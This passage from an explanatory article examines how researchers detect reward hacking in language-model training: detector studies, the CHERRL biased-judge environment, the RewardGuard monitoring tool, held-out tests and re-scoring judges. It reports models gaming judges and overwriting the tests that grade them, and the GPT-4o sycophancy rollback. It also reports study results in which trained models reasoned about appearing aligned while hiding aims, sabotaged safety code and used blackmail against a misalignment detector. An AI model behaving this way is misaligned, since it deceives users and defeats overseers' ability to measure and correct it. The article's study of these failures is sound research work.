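Removing the specification gaming and proxy optimisation detectors hurt performance most, and both take the true reward as an input. Most training logs, including the coding assistant's, don't contain the true reward. A developer who had a reliable true score for every rollout could plot it beside the proxy reward and see any divergence directly. The headline result therefore comes from an easier situation than most developers face. Shihab and colleagues list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation.

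There is no reported result for the system without both of these detectors. The closest available result is the one-class SVM's score of 0.65, which it achieved using statistics of the reward signal. Those statistics describe the reward as a whole, not its components, so the score is only a rough guide to how well a detector could perform using a log of the components.

The specification-gaming detector would also be difficult to reproduce. It uses KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions, to measure changes in the ratio. But the paper defines the baseline as a single number, the median ratio over normal episodes, and doesn't explain how to turn the ratios into distributions.

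If the test score is treated as the true objective in the coding assistant example, the ratio of composite reward to test score rises from 0.45/0.40 = 1.125 to 0.622/0.42 = 1.48. The difference between the two ratios is 0.36, which exceeds the threshold of 0.3, but the natural logarithm of their quotient is 0.27, which does not. Both are reasonable measures of change, so the result depends on which one is used. The ratio is also undefined when the true reward is zero, as it would be for the CoastRunners boat if the true objective were to finish the race.

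The exploitation detector is similarly ambiguous because the paper gives two different rules for it. The first flags scores more than 3 median absolute deviations from the median. The second flags scores more than 3 interquartile ranges (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile or below the 25th. For normally distributed scores, the first rule would flag about 4 percent of episodes and the second about two in a million.

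### Who supplied the labels?

Experts labelled only a seventh of the episodes. For the other 13,091, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Measuring accuracy against these labels would compare the detectors with their own output. The researchers acknowledge this and say they calculated accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. But they also report precision and recall for two other studies, one in custom environments and one in simulated applications, without saying who labelled those episodes.

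The detectors' thresholds were chosen by cross-validation on the expert-labelled set to maximize F1. This usually makes results look slightly better than they would be on new data. The effect is probably small here, because varying the main settings changed F1 by only 0.03 to 0.06.

The timing figures are harder to accept. The paper reports that hacking emerged between episodes 200 and 800 of training and that the system detected it 12.3 episodes after onset on average. But 15 environments, 5 algorithms and 10 random seeds would make 750 runs, so the 15,247 recorded episodes would average about 20 per run. Even if some algorithms could not run in some environments, that total would cover only 19 runs of 800 episodes each. The researchers may have kept a small sample of episodes from each run, but the paper doesn't say so, and gaps between the recorded episodes would make a delay of 12.3 episodes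 difficult to measure.

The team later rewrote the paper around another method, Evaluator Stress Tests, which alters outputs and checks how their scores change. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) reports the same 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall for the new method, on the same number of expert-labelled episodes. Its appendices still describe the six original detectors and repeat their results category by category. The matching figures therefore do not confirm the earlier results, and they more likely describe the original detectors than the new method.

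### What if reward hacking is rare?

Precision depends on how common hacking is among the episodes tested. Of the 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, about 459 were hacked and 1,697 were not. With a recall of 81.7 percent, the system caught about 375 of the hacked episodes. With a precision of 78.4 percent, it raised about 478 alarms in total, of which about 103 were false. It therefore raised a false alarm on about 6 percent of the episodes that were not hacked.

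If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, these would be the results for 10,000 episodes:

| Episodes that are hacked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 5% | 409 | 579 | 41% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1% |

If 1 percent of episodes were hacked, a reviewer would read about eight flagged episodes for each hacked one. The study's rate of 21.3 percent is probably higher than in many ordinary projects, partly because three of the environments were built to elicit hacking, though nobody knows the typical rate.

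Even with a stricter threshold, most alarms would be false if hacking were rare. Shihab and colleagues estimate that such a threshold could raise precision to between 85 and 90 percent, with recall of 65 to 70 percent. If 1 percent of episodes were hacked, that precision would fall to between 17 and 25 percent.

The calculation is less discouraging when monitoring a whole run, because a rise in the share of flagged episodes can also reveal hacking. If hacking spread from none of the episodes to a fifth of them, that share would rise from 6 to 21 percent, which is easy to see in a few hundred episodes. This works only if the false-alarm rate in the run is known and steady, and the 6 percent is an average over very different environments. If all the false alarms came from three of the fifteen environments, and each environment supplied the same number of honest episodes, the rate in those three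 would be 30 percent, and a run there would look hacked even if it contained no hacking.

### A judge with a known bias

Labelling is even harder when a language model's reward comes from a judge. Wang and colleagues, whose experiments with biased judges supplied the onset estimates in the previous section, write an ordinary judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is noise. Reward hacking occurs when average B rises during training while average r_true stays level or falls. In a normal run, nobody can observe B or r_true separately.

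The researchers therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a bias of their own:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α × b

J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's rating of the answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for one particular feature and sets b to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The policy trains on J_biased, which equals J_unbiased + αb. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer with the feature gained half a point on top of a rating between 0 and 1. The ordinary judge has biases too, so "unbiased" means only that the rating contains no added bonus.

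They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The bonus rewarded particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a rigid three-part format. This made eight combinations of prompts and bias, and the model hacked the reward in six of them:

| Prompts and bias | Estimated onset (step) | Range of estimates | Odds ratio |
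|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer had the rewarded feature during the first 60 steps, divided by the same odds for the other answers. Good answers are those that the ordinary judge scored above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers. Onset tended to come later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the policy produces it more often and finds the bonus sooner. The pattern is consistent with how covariance affects the learning signal, but it is based on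 six runs.

The model didn't exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench. The researchers think both features were too rare in those settings for the model to find them in the time available.

### How CHERRL dates the onset

Wang and colleagues date the onset with two signals, both averaged over five neighbouring steps. One is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and unbiased scores of the N answers at a step:

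G = (1/N) Σ (J_biased − J_unbiased)

By the definition of J_biased, each difference is α × b. The gap is therefore

G = α × (average of b)

This is the weighted average of one reward component. With α = 0.5, the gap reaches the three thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 when 16, 20 and 24 percent of answers earn the bonus. Only the experimenters can see this component. To have the same information about the coding assistant, its developers would need to split the judge's rating into the part the code deserves and the part that comes from confident comments.

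The other signal is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, as detected by text patterns written for each run. An answer counts as high-scoring if its biased score is at least 0.99, and the researchers ignore steps with fewer than 20 such answers. The bonus lets an answer qualify with an unbiased score of 0.49 instead of 0.99, so shortcuts are more common in this group than among all answers.

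For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, the candidate onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. The official onset is the most common candidate. Both signals measure how common the shortcut is, and neither depends on whether the unbiased score has stopped rising. The procedure therefore identifies when a known shortcut has spread, which is a weaker condition than the researchers' own definition of reward hacking.

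In tests after training, all three models that had hacked the VerInstruct reward scored between 23.7 and 27.3 on an instruction-following benchmark, below the starting model's 31.7. On the medical benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8, and only the self-praise model fell below it, at 36.1. The models trained with the word and tone bonuses scored 44.4 and 43.2, while training without any bonus raised the score to 47.4. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires true performance to fall below that of the starting model, so the word and tone runs would not count on this measure, even though they improved less than the run without a bonus.

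The estimated onset of hacking also depends on the size of the bonus, α. In the HealthBench word experiment, the estimate was step 133 with α = 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. A larger bonus gives the policy a stronger incentive to hack, but it also means that fewer answers need to earn the bonus for the gap to reach the threshold. If the thresholds were the same in all three runs, a gap of 0.08 required 27 percent of answers to earn the bonus at α = 0.3 but only 8 percent at α = 1.0.

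Five of the researchers independently rated how visible the shortcut was in 120 answers from four runs, without knowing which stage of training each answer came from. All five agreed on 85 answers. Two of them also scored answers from 24 training steps using the ordinary judge's rubric, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. These checks support the labels, although the raters all helped write the paper.

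*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict reward hacking before training begins, places the onset later, at the first step where at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. In CHERRL's HealthBench word run, 40 percent of high-scoring answers contained the shortcut at step 103 and 60 percent at step 111, so a 50 percent rule would put the onset at least 12 steps after CHERRL's step 91. The gap would be much larger in the format run, where the shortcut spread slowly. Whether an error of 20 steps is small or large therefore depends on the run and on the definition of onset.

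### Finding the onset in saved answers

Wang and colleagues used these six runs to test a language-model agent that looks for reward hacking in saved training records. For each answer, the agent receives the training step, the prompt, the answer itself, the total score and the rubric. It can read samples, compute statistics, run its own Python programs and keep a list of hypotheses. It reports the step at which hacking began, with evidence.

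In successful cases, the agent sampled answers from early, middle and late training and looked for a habit that had become more common. It then measured how common the habit was at several steps to find where the rise began, and examined the steps around that point more closely. In one run, it found that medical answers increasingly ended with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more, and it traced the rise to step 91, the official onset.

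The researchers tested the agent with two models from the Qwen family. They compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, which had the same records but none of the specialised tools. The table gives errors relative to the official onset. The last column shows how far the estimates fell outside the range given by the 12 threshold pairs, summed over the six runs.

| Detector | Average error (steps) | Largest error (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges (steps) |
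|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 82 | 11 |
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 28 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 104 | 80 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 45 | 136 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 46 | 180 | 224 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 70 | 302 | 329 |

The best version placed four of the six onsets inside the range and missed the other two by 5 and 6 steps. Its largest error was on the format run, where it placed the onset at step 383 instead of 301, still within the range of 301 to 443. This version cost about 5 cents per run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus.

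Two of the detectors used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, but only one had specialised tools, so comparing them shows what the tools added. The average error was 20 steps with the tools and 33 without. With only six runs, one difficult case can decide the ranking, and here the advantage came from the VerInstruct word run, where the estimate was 16 steps late with the tools and 104 without. Over the other five runs, Claude Code, which lacked the tools, was slightly closer to the official onsets, with a total error of 94 steps against 104, although its estimates fell further outside the ranges.

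The researchers also tried two simpler monitors that judged answers from fixed training steps without comparing steps. Each missed three of the six runs, and giving one of them the total score did not help.

The agents sometimes estimated the onset closely but misidentified the cause. In the tone run, the two versions of the specialised agent were 7 and 15 steps late, and attributed the change to padding with comments about the answer and to growing length. In the HealthBench self-praise run, one version was only one step early but described the exploit as a format template. The researchers did not score these descriptions. Identifying the cause matters as much to a developer as dating the onset, because a penalty on length would not fix a judge that rewards warm closing phrases.

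Consistent estimates were not always accurate either. When the researchers repeated the test on four runs, Claude Code with Opus gave the most consistent estimates, but its average estimate for one of them, the format run, was 180 steps too early.

The agent also needs enough training steps to compare. When the researchers severely limited its tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of training, where the shortcut was obvious. In a development run with an older model, it looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset at step 631, while the official onset was step 116. A person checking a run by hand could make the same mistake by reading only the latest high-scoring answers.

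Two features of the test make the results hard to apply to a run in progress. The agent worked on complete records, so it could use late answers, in which the shortcut was obvious, to decide what to look for in earlier ones. A live monitor at step 91 would not have the later answers. Wang and colleagues also tested the detectors only on the six runs in which hacking occurred, so the results include no false-alarm rate. They could have measured one on other runs, including the two in which the model did not exploit the bonus and the two trained without any bonus. An agent that also reported hacking in all four of these runs would have received the same scores.

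### Component shares remain untested

The researchers withheld the unbiased score, the bonus and the two judges' separate results from CHERRL's detectors because they had used these values to define the onset. The experiment therefore measures what a detector can learn from answers and a total score, and doesn't show whether a record of components would have improved the estimates. Revealing the bonus would have made the task trivial, since its average is one of the two signals that define the onset. A fairer test would log several ordinary components, such as tests passed and format, and leave the bias hidden inside the judge's rating.

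The six detectors for games and robots don't fill this gap because they compared a total proxy reward with a true one. *RH-Detect* (2026), a newer benchmark with more than 130,000 multiple-choice items, doesn't fill it either. Its labels mark which continuations of a text are reward hacking, and a text alone has no history of component averages to analyse.

RewardGuard, the commercial tool that compares component shares with an expected split, has no published test of this kind either. In the sample report in its package documentation, one component supplies 75.2 percent of the reward instead of the expected 60, and the other supplies 24.8 percent instead of 40, so RewardGuard flags both as imbalanced. The report gives no information on whether the policy was reward hacking.

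The sample also contains two inconsistent recommendations. One is to multiply the two weights by 0.82 and 1.54, which would bring the split to about 62 and 38 percent if behaviour stayed the same. The other, in the summary, is to lower the first weight and raise the second by about 15.2 percent each, which would leave the split at 69 and 31 percent, still outside the tool's 5-point tolerance.

As of October 2026, no published test appears to have measured how often flags based on component shares catch known reward hacking, or how often they fire on healthy runs. So when such a tool flags the coding assistant because the judge's share has risen from 33 to 43 percent, the assistant's developers have no measured error rate to help them decide whether to trust the flag.

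## Can a composite score show that a model is misaligned?

Some monitoring tools reduce the whole record to one number, as well as flagging individual components. The paid tier of RewardGuard reports an alignment score from 0 ("misaligned" in its documentation) to 1 ("fully aligned"). In the product announcement, its developer describes the aim as "quantifying alignment".

A separate program computes this composite alignment score from the reward record. The policy doesn't train on it, unlike the composite reward (for example, the coding assistant's 0.622). Both numbers combine several measurements, and people can mistake either for a verdict on the model.

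According to its documentation, RewardGuard first measures the run's normal ratio of components during a warm-up, which lasts 300 steps by default. It then computes a z-score for each component against that baseline and passes the largest through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score above 0.75 counts as "ok", a score above 0.5 as a warning, and anything lower as critical.

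Anyone who concludes from a low score that a model is misaligned relies on three claims:

1. The change in the score reveals how the policy now earns its reward.
2. The policy earns it that way by exploiting a flaw, not by doing better work.
3. The exploit reflects what the model pursues in general, including outside this training run.

Concluding from an alarm that a model is misaligned requires separate evidence that the alarm reflects a real exploit and that the exploit comes with wider misalignment, and the uncertainties compound. If half of a tool's alarms reflected real exploits, and one in ten of those exploits came with wider misalignment, only one alarm in twenty would identify a misaligned model.

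### One total, two histories

Suppose a second training run of the coding assistant starts from the same baseline but ends with different component averages. Most of its gain comes from the tests, whereas most of the original run's gain came from the judge's rating.

| Component | Weight | Baseline | Judge-led run | Test-led run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Judge's rating | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
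| Format | 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Composite reward** | | **0.45** | **0.622** | **0.622** |

The composite reward is 0.622 in both the judge-led run and the test-led run, so it can't show which component the gain came from. In the judge-led run, the judge's rating supplied 70 percent of the gain and tests supplied 7 percent. In the test-led run, tests supplied 77 percent and the judge's rating supplied none.

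An alignment score based on the largest z-score may do no better. If each component's average has a baseline standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example, the format component has a z-score of 20 in both runs. No other component exceeds that, so the two runs get the same score.

Using shares of the reward instead would separate the two runs only slightly. Suppose each share normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest deviation is then 6.4 standard deviations in the judge-led run, where the tests' share fell from 53 to 41 percent, and 4.6 in the test-led run, where the judge's share fell from 33 to 24 percent. RewardGuard's default threshold is 2.5, so it would flag both runs, even though the assistant in the test-led run may simply have become better at passing tests. Counting only rises gives 5.0 and 3.2, which are still above the threshold.

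The documentation does not make clear which quantity the tool converts to z-scores. Its example output lists −0.4 for a task component and +2.8 for a safety component. These can't be z-scores of two shares that add up to 100 percent, because those z-scores would be equal and opposite. The figures may be placeholders, but a user needs to know what the tool measures before interpreting the score.

### Adding up flags

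A developer could instead build an alignment score by adding points for several flags. Suppose run A triggers a flag for the judge's rising share, while run B triggers one for reward variance and another for answer length. If the three flags are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 points, run A looks more suspicious, with 0.5 points to run B's 0.4. If every flag is worth 0.3 points, run B looks more suspicious, with 0.6 points to run A's 0.3. The developer can't use the training record to justify either set of points, and would need runs in which people had already established whether hacking occurred to choose between them on evidence.

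Some signals also overlap. When the judge's share rises, the other components' shares must together fall by the same amount, so a score that adds a flag for each change may count one event two or three times.

Signals can also cancel out. If the test score falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while the judge's rating rises from 0.50 to 0.70, their z-scores are −10 and +10, and the average is zero. The policy could have learned to raise the judge's rating instead of writing working code. Averaging the absolute values prevents the cancellation, but the average is then 10 whether the test score fell or rose by 0.20.

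RewardGuard takes the largest z-score, which avoids both the choice of points and the cancellation. But a run with one unusual component gets the same score as a run with five equally unusual ones, and every added component makes a false alarm more likely.

### Better answers or a flattered judge?

Reading the components separately distinguishes runs with identical totals, but it doesn't show that the judge-led run involved an exploit. The judge's rating rose by 0.40. If 0.35 of that came from clearer code and 0.05 from the judge's bias toward confident comments, the assistant mostly improved. If the figures were reversed, it mostly learned to exploit that bias. The log would contain the same 0.90 in either case. In CHERRL, the environment with deliberately biased judges, the researchers could separate the two parts only because they had added the bias themselves.

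There is good reason to distrust automatic raters. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases related to model-specific styles and answer order. A policy trained on such a score can gain reward by becoming wordier or more confident. But a rater with these biases may also give good answers high scores, so the biases alone don't show why a particular score rose.

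The test-led run may not be much safer, even though tests check what the code does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) introduces a coding environment for Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in which the policy can overwrite the tests that grade its answer. If the policy replaces them with a check that its answer is sure to pass, the environment gives full marks for correctness, whatever the code does.

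The reward had two components, 3.0 points for correctness and 0.5 for format. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 percent of its answers. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79 percent of its answers to a separate set of problems passed the model's own check but failed the real tests. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests. Models trained the same way without the loophole almost never did either.

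The log of reward components from such a run looks like a log of successful training. The correctness score climbs, and the format score can't rise by more than half a point. If every answer earned full marks, correctness would supply 3.0 of the 3.5 points, or 86 percent of the reward, which would suit a designer who wanted the main task to dominate. No minor component dominates the reward, and the reward doesn't include a judge whose scores might be suspect.

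The speed of the rise might help reveal reward hacking. The problems were of medium or high difficulty, and the untrained model solved about 20 percent of the training set, so a sudden jump towards full marks would deserve attention. But a more capable model could also make a large jump by solving the problems properly, and an exploit that appeared in only some answers would produce a more believable curve. The coding assistant's rise from 0.40 to 0.62 in the test-led run could come from real improvement or from an exploit.

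RewardGuard's warm-up would also be awkward here because its 300 steps are calls to the monitor. A team that called it once per training step would never see a score, because the Qwen3-4B runs lasted only 200 steps. A team that called it once per answer would complete the baseline in the second batch of 256 answers, long before the exploit spread. Any large change after that would lower the score, so the tool would flag both the exploit and rapid learning that involved no exploit.

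### From one exploit to a general trait

Even a confirmed exploit, such as the boat's circling in the lagoon, may reflect only one faulty reward rather than a trait that carries over to other tasks. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes a single loophole in a single environment from "portable proxy optimization", a broader tendency to organise behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards. Researchers can't tell which of these a model has learned from the reward record of the original environment alone, because they need to observe the model in other situations.

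There is evidence that reward hacking can carry over into other misaligned behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about possible exploits, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to those exploits. As the model learned to hack, its results on every misalignment test got worse. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it code from a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

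The study also found that the reward record was a poor predictor of these results. In some runs, a line in the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Those models still hacked in over 99 percent of cases, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. One interpretation is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns to act like an untrustworthy assistant, while a model with permission to hack learns only to do what the prompt allows.

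*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this pattern with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. It used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and the policy could pass only by exploiting one of the loopholes described in the prompt. After training, automated auditors put each model through fictional situations, including one in which it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that detects misalignment. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour into one score, where higher is worse.

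| Training | Rate of hacking at the end | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | about 100% | 0.25–0.36 in five runs |
| Prompt presenting hacking as acceptable | about 100% | close to models that never learned to hack |
| Documents presenting hacking as acceptable, then ordinary prompt | about 100% | 0.37–0.55 in four runs |

All these models learned to pass the faulty tests almost every time, so their final rewards would look much the same, but they behaved very differently elsewhere. The synthetic documents had a very different effect from the prompt. They made the models describe reward hacking more favourably, and those models became the most misaligned of the three groups. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail test, so part of that difference existed before reinforcement learning began.

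How long the hacking lasted was also a poor measure of the damage. In the runs with documents, misalignment rose while the exploit was spreading and then stayed level, probably because an exploit that every answer uses no longer supplies a learning signal. The score could have stayed bad for a thousand more steps without the model getting steadily worse.

These results come from a small number of runs on one model, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the behaviour. Results on other open models are more mixed. In one set of experiments, models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families reliably learned to hack, but only some became more misaligned, and mainly on two of the tests. In another, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B trained on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks. Both became frequent reward hackers, even in some new environments, but their scores on the six tests from the Anthropic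 study stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 also sometimes failed before this training. Nobody has established why the results differ. Possible reasons include the choice of model, the variety of exploits and whether researchers described the exploits beforehand.

Reward hacking is therefore a reason to test a model for wider misalignment, but neither hacking nor a clean record shows whether the model is misaligned. After Anthropic's researchers gave their misaligned model standard safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on longer tasks. A composite score computed from the chat training would have looked excellent despite this misbehavior.

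### Choosing which runs to read

Supporters of composite scores can reply that a score can be useful even if it doesn't prove that a model is misaligned. Suppose a team has 50 finished runs, five of which involve reward hacking, and has time to read answers from only ten. Ten runs chosen at random would include one of the five on average. If the ten runs with the worst alignment scores included four of them, the score would save the team a lot of work and take very little compute, even though the other six were healthy.

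This is a good reason to keep such scores, as long as the team uses them only to decide which runs to read first. How much time they save depends on how well they rank runs, which RewardGuard's developer has not reported. A sigmoid is also poorly suited to ranking extreme cases, because it is nearly flat at both ends. For example, a simple sigmoid that passes through 0.5 at a z-score of 2.5 turns z-scores of 4.6, 6.4 and 20 into 0.11, 0.02 and 0.00. Ranking the runs by z-score would be clearer.

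RewardGuard also outputs the z-scores, the component ratios and a "drift velocity", which is the slope of a line fitted to the last 30 scores. The slope helps to distinguish a lasting decline from a brief spike. Someone who read these alongside the score would quickly be able to tell the judge-led run from the test-led one.

A team that reads only the lowest-scoring runs will never find exploits that the score misses. Also reading two or three runs picked at random from the rest would give the team some chance of catching a case like the Qwen3-4B one, and over time would show how often a hacked run gets a good score.

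### When the tool corrects the weights

A ranking does not change the training run, unlike the automatic reweighting in RewardGuard's paid tier. When the tool flags a component, it adjusts the weights by 0.2 of the required correction at each step. If the policy's behaviour stayed the same, each step would close a fifth of the remaining gap, leaving about 11 percent of the original imbalance after ten steps and about 1 percent after twenty. The alignment score would recover as the imbalance shrank.

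Whether the correction improves later training depends on why the balance changed, which the tool doesn't know. Suppose it aims to restore the baseline shares of 53, 33 and 13 percent. These are the weights it would arrive at for the two runs if the component averages stayed fixed:

| Weights | Tests passed | Judge's rating | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Corrected, judge-led run | 0.716 | 0.209 | 0.075 |
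| Corrected, test-led run | 0.518 | 0.402 | 0.080 |

In the judge-led run, the correction moves weight from the judge to the tests, as a developer who suspected flattery might do. In the test-led run, it moves weight from the tests to the judge, although the test score is the one that improved. The assistant would then earn more reward for pleasing the judge, so the tool could encourage the exploit it is supposed to prevent. If the assistant had raised its test score by tampering with the tests, a lower weight on the tests would reduce the incentive to tamper, but tampering would still be possible. When only one component varies among the answers to a prompt, GRPO's normalisation cancels its weight, so the correction would have no effect on the update for that prompt.

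The correction also makes the log harder to read. With the new weights, the composite reward in the judge-led run falls from 0.622 to 0.564 even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. Someone reading the chart later could mistake this drop for a loss of ability. Saving the unweighted components and every weight change avoids that confusion. RewardGuard lets users switch off automatic correction, and in its sample code the training program applies the corrected weights only after a critical flag.

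Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives similar advice about weights but leaves the adjustment to people. It is part of a guide to AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better programs by maximising a score. The guide warns that AlphaEvolve may increase one part of a weighted sum and ignore the rest. It recommends lowering that part's weight and says that calibrating the weights may take two or three trial runs. Adjusting the weights by hand is slower, but people can look at the programs from each trial before deciding what to change.

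### What good aggregate results missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and rolled it back within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the company's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

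Adding a component can change which answer training favours, even if the main component's weight stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.60 and a flattering one 0.50, so training favours honesty. If user feedback is then added with a weight of 0.3, and users score the honest answer 0.40 and the flattering one 0.80, the totals become 0.72 and 0.74, and training favours flattery. The average total reward rises as the policy changes. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives neither weights nor component averages. For the same reason, the account doesn't show whether a chart of the components would have exposed the problem.

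The company's other summary measures looked good. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, raised no general concern, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But these trials use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the trial and the reward. None of the company's deployment evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

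Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because trial users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good.

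The episode is consistent with a faulty combination of rewards, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had another aim. It still raised concerns, including about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model. A developer can fix a reward that encourages harmful behaviour without first deciding whether the model is misaligned.

A later case was much less serious but easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Users and employees noticed the change, which no failing evaluation or spike in a training metric had revealed. Much of it came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins.

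To find the cause, investigators compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with other outputs from the same task, checking each reward signal separately. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they examined, it tended to give higher scores to outputs with the words. This comparison required the individual outputs and their component scores, and could not have been made from averages over the run.

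OpenAI had applied that reward only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The company thinks the habit spread partly because later training reused the models' own outputs. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and picked up the habit too. Carry-over from one setting to another is therefore not enough to establish misalignment, because the behavior that carries over may be as harmless as mentioning goblins.

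## How do held-out measures and re-scoring test a suspicion?

The judge's rating of the coding assistant rose from 0.50 to 0.90, but the assistant's developers can't tell from the training record alone whether the code got better. To find out, they can track a measure that training never rewarded, have a different judge score the saved answers, or alter the answers and see how the original judge's scores change.

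### Scores that never enter the reward

A held-out measure is a measure of quality that developers record during training but leave out of the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls, the extra reward probably doesn't reflect better work.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made a well-known version of this comparison in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised against an imitation, its score kept rising, while the large model's score typically rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites this work as evidence that hard optimisation against a fixed, imperfect reward model ends in reward hacking. It applies the same idea to current training by having two judges grade answers to a separate set of prompts every 20 steps. One judge supplies the training reward,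 and the other is a stronger model from a different family.

For code, hidden tests can do this without a judge. *X-Coder* (2026), which describes training a model for competitive programming, reports a manual check of 700 answers to 175 benchmark problems. Sixty answers contained a hacking pattern. In 56 of these, the program stored the sample outputs from the problem statement, and in the other four it printed a constant or a crude guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct algorithm and didn't need the stored outputs.

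Hacking therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score, but 59 of the 134 answers that failed, or 44 percent, contained a hacking pattern. The training reward was the fraction of tests passed, so a program that stored a few correct outputs could still earn partial credit if those cases were among the training tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the share of cheating among answers that pass the visible tests, not among failures. A developer needs to know which rate a report gives, because hacking can be rare among answers that pass but common among those that fail.

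Held-out measures also need enough data. If the coding assistant attempts 200 hidden problems and solves 42 percent, the standard error of that rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so a real improvement from 40 to 42 percent would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Detecting that improvement at two standard errors would take nearly 5,000 independent problems at each checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints attempt the same problems.

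The measure should also cover abilities that the reward ignores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward model that scored helpfulness on 66,000 general questions. DeepSeek trained this reward model on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but set no explicit length limit when using it to score answers, so its scores for longer answers were extrapolations. Regular coding tests would show whether the policy was getting worse at programming, which even an accurate helpfulness score wouldn't.

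### Asking three other judges

When no hidden tests exist, developers can re-score answers with other judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answered medical and scientific questions. During training, a judge compared each answer with a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it credited. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini as the judge or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive to run.

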